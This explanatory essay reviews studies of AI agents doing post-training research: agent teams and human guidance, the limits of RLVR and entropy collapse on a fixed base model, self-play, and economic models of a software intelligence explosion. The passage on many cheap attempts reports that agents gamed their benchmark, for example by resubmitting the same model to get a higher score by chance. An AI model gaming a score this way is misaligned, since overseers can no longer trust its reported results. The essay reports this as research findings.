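The results of the two studies differ on how much human guidance helps. Wen and colleagues gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague research direction, and let the agents in another team choose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents in the other team soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

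Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. Thirty runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either.

The type of guidance may explain part of the difference. Agents in the second study received specific ideas from the researchers, and Wen and colleagues had noticed during development that specific ideas prepared in advance worked much worse than vague directions. The agents in the second study also used a newer model and began with a literature survey, so they may have needed less help. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind. The studies suggest that agents with a clear score don't need an expert to give them ideas, but that a team may need a push to try different things.

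The agents in the second study also changed strategy when a different one scored better. For two of the ten behaviours, they switched from SFT to preference optimization during the search. They could see one another's results on a shared ranking, so an agent could learn that another approach worked before trying it. Each attempt also started in a fresh session with only a file of notes, instead of hours of detailed work on the old plan. Either could have made switching easier. When Chen and colleagues stopped agents from reading one another's results in one test, the improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible maximum, but they ran each version only once.

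### Agents with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no score to improve. They took one question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data before anyone knows the right answers.

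For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to pay for its own model, and a separate budget for GPUs. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original researchers then graded each paper from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personality a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed in advance had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled the ones the original researchers had started with.

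The agents had trouble when an idea seemed not to work. The agent studying personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent studying tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and never tried another in the 110 hours left before its original deadline. It wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no advantage for detecting errors. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no signal of that kind could work.

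The agents also sent drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed better experiments. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent found more realistic data, but it spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days and again produced nothing new of importance.

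Two questions are a small sample. The graders had already answered both questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some members of the team were known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. And because the agents had to produce a paper, they couldn't report that they had no good answer. Even so, the faults were basic, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow, and both graders were confident in their verdicts.

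### Why the results differ, and which case post-training resembles

When an agent has a clear score, it can keep its best attempt. On an open question, an agent has to decide what would count as an answer. When an experiment fails, it also has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too small.

But a score wasn't enough for the lone agents in PostTrainBench. In the sessions where they trained at all, they trained about six times on average, while the teams in Chen and colleagues' study tried around 150 methods for each behaviour. Whether an agent abandons a bad plan matters a great deal when it makes only six attempts, but less when a team makes 150 and its agents can copy one another's successes.

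Most post-training experiments have a score, so agents are well suited to them. But the few decisions without a score may be disproportionately important. They include which abilities the model should have, how to test them, how much of one to give up for another, and whether a disappointing method deserves a larger trial. Inventing a method such as RLVR is also open-ended at first, although researchers can score the method once it exists. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended, and nobody seems to have measured the share for post-training.

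### Many attempts in place of judgement

Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste. They argue that if good taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, trying a diverse set of directions might work just as well.

Simple arithmetic supports them up to a point. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

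1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 20% of an experienced researcher's ideas work, but only 1% of an agent's do. The researcher has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The agent has a 78% chance in 150 attempts, despite being twenty times worse at choosing what to try.

This only works if attempts are cheap. At the H100 price, 150 half-hour runs would cost about $225 in processor time. If each attempt were as large as Khatri and colleagues' smallest comparisons of reinforcement learning recipes, 150 would cost about $1.5 million, and it would be worth paying a good researcher to choose five to run. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem in their own field, because some bad behaviour may appear only when a model works on a task for days. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, which would automate some of the judgement.

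The attempts also have to be different from each other. If the agent's 150 attempts were 15 ideas tried ten times each, with the same result every time, its chance of success would fall from 78% to 14%. The agents that crowded into self-training had this problem, and so did the one that trained 14 versions with SFT. Assigning directions can help, as long as somebody includes the right one.

Finally, the score has to reward what the developer wants, because agents that make many attempts will also find its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in their study for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't exploit. In that case, post-training research would still need human judgement, but mostly before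 the search begins.

AI reviewers might eventually take over part of this too, by scoring open-ended work. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments correctly identified many of the faults in the two papers, but one outside reviewing program recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its advice too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the experiments can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

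## How far improvement can go on a fixed base model

Many cheap attempts can make up for poor judgement, but agents can only find improvements that exist. If they keep changing the post-training of a single base model, the gains may run out however many recipes they try. Four things could set a ceiling:

1. What the base model can already produce. RLVR reinforces correct answers that the model wrote itself. If the model never solves a problem, there is no correct answer to reinforce.
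2. Loss of variety. As training makes successful answers more probable, the model tries fewer alternatives and becomes less likely to find a better one.
3. The supply of tasks with reliable checks. A problem teaches the model nothing more once the model always solves it, so training needs new and harder problems that a program can mark.
4. Errors in the model's own judgements. A model can write and mark its own exercises, but then it also learns from its marking mistakes.

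### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. As with repeated research attempts, a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts.

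Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RLVR, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better than the base model with one attempt and much worse with 256. It has become more reliable on a problem the base model could already solve, which researchers call sharpening. If it had gained a new ability, it would solve some problem that the base model never solves, and so have an advantage even with many attempts.

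Yue and colleagues found curves that crossed like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could solve.

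The base models could have succeeded by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the models' correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because it is almost impossible to pass a full set of program tests by luck.

Even if the base model sets the ceiling, ordinary RLVR stops far below it. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and the trained models' pass@1 was always more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. An agent that closed half of this gap would raise pass@1 by more than 20 points without adding any new ability.

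### The replies

One reply, made by Nvidia researchers in *ProRL* (2025), is that RLVR does add ability if training goes on for long enough. But Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that the ProRL model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. It improved again when they had it write 512 answers to each problem instead of 16. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 99% chance in 512, so training with 512 answers can use many more hard problems.

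Another 174 hours of training on 64 H100s raised the model's score only from 61.7 to 63.0 in mathematics and from 52.0 to 54.2 in programming. That is about 11,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $33,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. With 16 answers per problem, the mathematics score never rose by more than 0.4 points. The plateau was therefore partly due to the training method, as Liu, Lu and colleagues argue, but getting past it was slow and expensive.

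Another reply is that pass@k at large k is the wrong measure. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's other solutions rarer, and may do the same on related problems. Pass@256 would then tend to fall even if the model were also learning something new.

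They tested this by training a model with 7 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems for 20 epochs. On two difficult tests, average pass@1 hardly changed between epochs 5 and 20, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds in 0.2% of attempts will fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

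Chen, Zheng and colleagues then concentrated training on problems that the model rarely or never solved. GRPO skips a problem when every answer in a group is wrong, but their method penalises those answers, which leaves more probability for ones the model hasn't tried. This raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. But the gain was only three of AIME's 30 problems, and on three larger tests it was 0.4 points or less. This is good evidence that developers can avoid most of the narrowing, but much weaker evidence that RLVR adds a lot of new ability.

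Other results from 2026 support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Without that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But the paper also reports that longer training brought a modest real gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concludes that RLVR changes which answers a model gives without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end.

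Sharpening can bring new problems within reach, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will get all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, without teaching the model any new kind of step, the model will solve the problem in about 8% of attempts.

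The base model therefore seems to set a loose limit on improvement. RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, which can help a model get further on long problems. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and leading companies may achieve more with more varied tasks and more compute.

### Performance bought with variety

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. It is zero when the model is certain and log 2, or about 0.69, when the model is split evenly between two tokens. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell sharply at the start of reinforcement learning and then approached zero, while performance rose quickly and then levelled off. In runs with 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps used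 up 73% of the entropy on average and produced 76% of the total gain.

They fitted a simple law to these runs:

R = −a·e^H + b

R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. When H falls to 0, e^H is 1 and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a.

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the model scores 44% at an entropy of 0.6, 53% at 0.3, and 60% at zero. More training of the same kind can't raise the score any further, because entropy can't fall below zero.

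Cui and colleagues fitted the law to the first 36 steps of training and used it to predict the next 200. Their typical error for the final score was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. The law's constants also changed smoothly with model size, so results from small models could help predict the ceiling of a larger one in the same family.

An agent could use such forecasts to abandon poor runs early. But Cui and colleagues also found that three reinforcement learning algorithms followed the same curve. If that holds generally, an agent that only swapped one algorithm of this kind for another would get the same final score each time. Khatri and colleagues, however, found changes that raised the ceiling they fitted to their own runs, so not every change to a recipe leaves the final score the same.

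Cui and colleagues don't regard the ceiling as a limit of reinforcement learning. They say the law may not be universal, and they fitted it only to runs in which nobody tried to preserve entropy. Entropy falls mainly when training reinforces tokens that the model already considered probable, so they limited how far training could change the probabilities of a small share of these tokens. According to *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, the better of their two methods raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 with GRPO to 52.2. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only about two points.

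Keeping entropy up isn't a complete solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that one of Cui and colleagues' methods slowed the collapse but didn't always prevent it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that performance suffers both when entropy collapses and when it grows too large. Some evidence even suggests that deliberately reducing entropy can help, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats it as an open question whether entropy affects performance directly. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's answers as random as the base model's, the trained model still did worse than the base model at large k. Entropy is a useful warning sign, but restoring it doesn't necessarily bring back lost solutions.

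In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) found where the solutions disappear. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every solution. For instance, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or 5 − 9 + 7 × 4. A model that always begins with "4 ×" will never find the second solution, which begins with "5 −".

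The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter model changed during training. Solution coverage is the share of all valid solutions that appeared across 320 attempts.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Whether training broadened or narrowed the model depends on which checkpoint is used for comparison. Pass@256 rose at first, largely because the base model seldom used the required answer format, and then fell as the model settled on a few openings. It ended below its peak but still above the base model's value.

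The trained model could still carry out many of the solutions it no longer tried. When Zhou and Li chose its opening, such as "4 ×", it finished with a valid solution of that type 21.2% of the time, up from 1.8% without the help. They also blended some of the model's later layers with those from step 50, which increased solution coverage by 37% without lowering pass@1. Some of the lost variety is therefore recoverable, and an agent could test a repair like this with little compute.

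### Running out of useful problems

Even a model that keeps its variety needs problems of the right difficulty. GRPO needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to each problem. A group of eight answers contains both 99% of the time if the model solves the problem in half of its attempts, but only 8% of the time if it solves the problem in 1% or 99% of them. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' run, the share of training weight on problems that the model got right at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%.

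Agents can collect more problems or write programs that generate them, which is fairly easy in arithmetic and programming but much harder where there is no reliable way to mark the answers. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that tasks in ordinary language often lack automatic checks, unlike board games, where the rules decide who has won. A loop that depends on such checks could bring a model to a high level in mathematics but do little to improve how it gives advice or chooses research questions.

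### Models that set their own exercises

A model can also write its own problems. In Absolute Zero (2025), a model sets itself programming tasks, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. R-Zero (2025) uses two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. According to *SPADE* (2026), the Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers to the same question vary, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. But R-Zero's gains level off after a few rounds.

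Without an outside check, a system can treat the Solver's most common answer as correct. This can help at first and then stop helping, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The model is right in 60% of its attempts on 70% of the questions and in 40% of its attempts on the rest, so its average score is 54%.

With enough attempts, the majority answer is right on the first group of questions and wrong on the second. If training makes the model always give the majority answer, its score rises to 70% and stays there. On each of the other 30%, it then gives the same wrong answer every time, so another vote can't correct it. A Challenger makes this worse if it looks for questions on which the Solver's answers are evenly split, because the majority answer is least reliable on those.

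Gains can also end because the questions lack variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that questions can look different while testing the same skills, and that a system that compares questions only within a batch may return to old types in later rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that long runs level off because the question writer learns to exploit its reward. It adds that once there is nothing more to learn from the questions, further training mostly teaches the model to imitate itself.

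Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments with a programming task. They distinguish the roles of proposing tasks, solving them and checking the answers, and argue that each round must produce more learnable information than the last. They suggest three ways to achieve this: letting stronger and weaker roles improve each other, increasing the model's size and the compute it uses to answer, and bringing in new information from outside. Only the first could work with a fixed model and no outside help.

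Systems that bring in outside material seem to keep improving for longer. *SPADE* describes PasoDoble, which bases its questions on pretraining text and keeps improving beyond the point where R-Zero stops. SPICE draws on a collection of documents. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* considers fully self-driven improvement an open problem because people wrote those documents. More recent systems also try to improve the grading. *J-Zero* (2026), for example, trains a judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver.

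### What faster rounds change

If there is a ceiling, faster research brings the model to it sooner. A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let S₀ be the starting score and C the ceiling, and suppose each round of research closes a share f of the remaining distance. After n rounds, the score is

S = C − (C − S₀)(1 − f)^n

With a starting score of 40, a ceiling of 70 and f = 0.3, the first round closes 30% of the 30-point gap and adds 9 points. The second adds 6.3, the third 4.4, and the tenth less than half a point. The table compares researchers who complete one round a month with agents that complete ten.

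| Time | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 month | 49.0 | 69.2 |
| 3 months | 59.7 | 70.0 |
| 10 months | 69.2 | 70.0 |

The agents lead by 20 points after one month and by less than one point after ten. Making them another ten times faster, or making each round close half the distance, would get them to 70 sooner but would not get them past it. To score 75, they would need to raise C.

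C depends on the methods agents use as well as on the base model, so it can change even when the base model's parameters are fixed. The ProRL model, for example, passed its apparent ceiling after researchers changed how many answers it wrote. If agents kept finding changes like that, progress would continue. The simple model describes the case where agents only get better at carrying out the same kind of improvement.

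### Ways to raise the ceiling

The most direct way to raise the ceiling is to use a better base model. Khatri and colleagues' recipe, for example, had a higher ceiling on a much larger model. But somebody has to pretrain the new model, and that happens outside the post-training loop. The overall pace of AI progress therefore depends partly on how often new base models are pretrained and how much agents can speed that up.

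Developers can also use a post-trained model to produce training data for the next base model. A reasoning model can write worked solutions, a program can discard those with wrong answers, and developers can add the rest to the pretraining text. Ettinger and colleagues similarly included reasoning traces in midtraining. The next round of post-training then starts with a model that has already learned from such solutions. This step is also outside the loop, although repeating only midtraining takes less compute than pretraining a new model.

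A fixed base model can improve by learning from a more capable model. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had higher pass@k than its base model at both small and large k. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher for only a few problems. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and then continued with GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This method changes only post-training, but the new ability comes from a teacher outside the loop, so a company that already has the most capable model has no better model to learn from.

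Tools and longer reasoning can improve results without a new base model. A model that can run code doesn't need to do long calculations itself, and one that can search the web can find facts it never learned. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that a system trained to use a search engine without any prepared questions and answers matched or exceeded strong systems trained with them. Khatri and colleagues found that the performance ceiling rose when they allowed the model longer answers. But both methods make every answer more expensive, and neither helps if the model can't identify which of its attempts is right.

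A better research agent also leaves the base model unchanged. If it only tunes recipes faster, it reaches the same performance limit sooner. It can raise that limit by finding a better method or by passing its own abilities on to the smaller model. Passing on abilities makes results from small models harder to interpret. The agents on PostTrainBench are far more capable than the small models they train, so they can write training examples that those models could never have produced. An agent has no such advantage when it post-trains a model as capable as itself. Claude Sonnet 5 did improve an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, but it did so by reducing bad behaviour, which may require less new ability than solving harder problems.

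## What faster post-training research would do to the overall pace of AI progress

AI progress also depends on pretraining, chips and data, so making post-training research five times as fast wouldn't make overall AI progress five times as fast. The overall gain depends partly on whether developers can keep adding post-training improvements to one base model or have to wait for a new one. Post-training also produces the models that work as research agents, so better post-training could speed up the rest of AI research too.

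### Adding up or taking turns

Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year on some index of ability, 4 from post-training research and 6 from everything else, and agents then make post-training research five times as fast. If the two sources of progress add up, post-training contributes 20 points a year instead of 4. The total rises to 26 points a year, which is 2.6 times as fast.

Suppose each generation of models takes ten months, six for the base model followed by four for post-training, and every generation brings the same improvement. If post-training becomes five times as fast, its four months shrink to 0.8 and a generation takes 6.8 months, so progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, since even instant post-training would leave the six months for the base model.

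| Speed-up of post-training research | Overall speed-up if the parts add | Overall speed-up if the stages take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 5 times | 2.6 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 1.56 |
| 100 times | 40.6 | 1.66 |

The first case applies to a developer who can keep improving the same base model. The Olmo 3 team did this when it extended a reinforcement learning run by 21 days and the model kept getting better. Some evidence also suggests that post-training has already raised the overall pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributes it to reasoning models.

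But the contributions add up this way only while post-training can keep improving the base model. In the example, post-training has to supply 20 points a year instead of 4. If developers replace the base model once a year and post-training can add at most 8 points to each one, the total is 14 points a year, and progress is only 1.4 times as fast.

The second case fits better when a team has to redo its post-training for every new base model, as the Olmo 3 team did when it searched for good settings. The overall speedup then depends heavily on post-training's share of the schedule. Olmo 3's base model took about 47 days and its post-training about nine, so making post-training five times as fast would have made the whole schedule only 1.15 times as fast. These figures leave out the months of research before the final runs. Faster post-training research saves even less time if a team develops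 its post-training recipe on smaller models while the large base model is still training.

When pretraining and post-training happen one after the other, a modest speed-up of pretraining helps more than another large speed-up of post-training. If agents also made the six months of work on the base model 1.5 times as fast, a generation would take 4.8 months and progress would be 2.1 times as fast, which is more than even a hundredfold speed-up of post-training alone could achieve. The most important effect of faster post-training research may therefore be that it produces better agents for pretraining research.

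### When progress feeds itself

If better agents improve AI software, and the improved software gives developers still better agents, progress could accelerate without more chips. This is a software-driven takeoff, which many researchers call a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency for each improvement to take more work than the last.

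Economists describe diminishing returns with r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency grows more slowly than effort, r is below 1.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and twice as many of them do twice as much work. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and progress speeds up if r is above 1. If r is 1.5, keeping up the old pace after a doubling takes 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, times as much effort. The developer now has twice as much, so if the first doubling took 12 months, the next takes about 9.5 and the one after that 7.6. If r is 0.8, the effort needed rises about 2.4 times while the effort available only doubles, so the doublings take 12, 14.3 and 17 months.

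*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, based on limited historical data. These estimates apply to a time when AI systems do all the research. In a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

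Even if experiments are cheap, r for post-training research on a single base model could start above 1 and soon fall below it. Past research benefited from a steady supply of new and larger base models, whereas gains on a single base model may run out.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI technology helps research. It can get more AI work out of the same chips, or it can reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Post-training research could do either. An agent that reduces the compute needed for training adds to the amount of AI work. One that teaches a model to recognise a bad experimental plan reduces the work that only people can do, which matters more if human judgement is the bottleneck. But the paper's model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

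### Whether labour can replace compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The objection is weakest where experiments need little compute, so post-training research could accelerate even if the objection holds for AI research in general.

How serious the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A standard formula for research effort F is

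F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens if compute stays the same while labour grows, when both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
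|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, the available compute limits total research effort, however much labour is added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other.

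In the first version of the estimate, what matters is the total amount of research compute. This gave σ = 2.58, which means that when researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute for each employee. The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the company's largest models, so they become more expensive as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many such experiments a company could run:

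E = x · (research compute / training compute)

This version gave σ = −0.10. σ can't be negative in this formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The two versions thus lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. In the first, a software intelligence explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. In the second, it could happen only if each discovery made the next one so much easier to find that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

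Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The second estimate therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, and they warn that its result could be "badly wrong". The first estimate changed to σ = 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

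The formula may also fail when labour grows enormously. If σ is 0.5 and both inputs start with equal weight, unlimited labour can at most double research effort, whatever the starting point. For a company with thousands of chips and a single researcher, this would mean that hiring a thousand more researchers could at most double its progress, which is absurd. Economists can learn from past data how companies respond to moderate price changes, but they can learn very little from it about a company whose labour grows a hundredfold within a year or two.

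In Whitfill and Wu's second version, low-compute experiments affect the result through x, which measures how much researchers gain by learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a full training run is just as informative, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed x, however large, doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. If post-training experiments needed a twentieth of the compute that pretraining experiments do, agents could run 20 times as many before compute ran short, but they would still reach a limit. To keep accelerating, they would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs, so that x kept growing.

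Post-training probably partly resembles both versions. Supervised fine-tuning on a small model is close to the first, since a team can split its compute into many short runs. Large-scale reinforcement learning is closer to the second, because Khatri and colleagues needed thousands of GPU-hours to compare two recipes.

### A feedback loop through one stage

A newer model makes it possible to consider post-training separately. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three quantities:

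1. The return to research, which is r. They estimate it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The increase in research effort that comes from a more capable model. They have almost no direct evidence on this.
3. The increase in model capabilities that comes from more efficient software. They estimate it at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

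Progress sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The missing quantity, the gain in AI research productivity from each additional point on the index, therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what has happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers no more productive at the start of this period and four times as productive at the end, the average gain was about 9% per point. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff and is probably too high, which would make the true gain lower. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress wasn't yet sustaining itself, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

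The same paper includes a model in which AI improves only one of two parts of training, which fits the case where agents speed up post-training but not pretraining. Suppose pretraining takes 60 units of compute and post-training takes 40. If agents make post-training ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 64. Before that gain, a 1% reduction in post-training compute reduces total compute by 0.4%. Afterward, it reduces the total by only about 0.06%, because post-training now takes just 4 of the 64 units.

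The threshold is also higher when the loop runs through post-training alone. Only 40% of an improvement in post-training carries over to overall progress, so each point on the index would have to make post-training research about 38% more productive instead of 15%, and even more as the cost of post-training falls. Cheap experiments would help because less of the agents' work would wait for compute, but each point's effect on productivity would have to be 2.5 times as large to make up for the smaller share.

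Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" of this kind, which end when the other part becomes the bottleneck or when the improving part reaches a natural limit. For instance, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, such as in getting better answers out of an existing model, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

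Two other possibilities in the paper are more favourable to post-training. One concerns data, which some researchers consider the main source of past progress. Filtering pretraining text more carefully may bring only a one-time gain, whereas AI systems could keep producing new post-training data and help design tasks for reinforcement learning. The other is that progress would speed up only in certain abilities. Work in programming and mathematics is useful for AI research and easy to check, so models could improve rapidly at both without getting much better at less well-defined work.

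Revenue can also connect the two stages, because a better post-trained model earns more money, which pays for more chips and larger base models. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a further model, but expect it to be slower than the effect on research itself. In a METR note on the paper (2026), two of its authors call the estimates "very loose" and say that the evidence doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

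### What the companies measure

AI companies have better data than outside economists, but they mostly publish figures on how much their researchers use AI. These figures have risen very quickly. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one of them, from an index Anthropic introduced in September.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic's staff collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated its automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Such tasks made up less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and about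 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of the work entirely without people.

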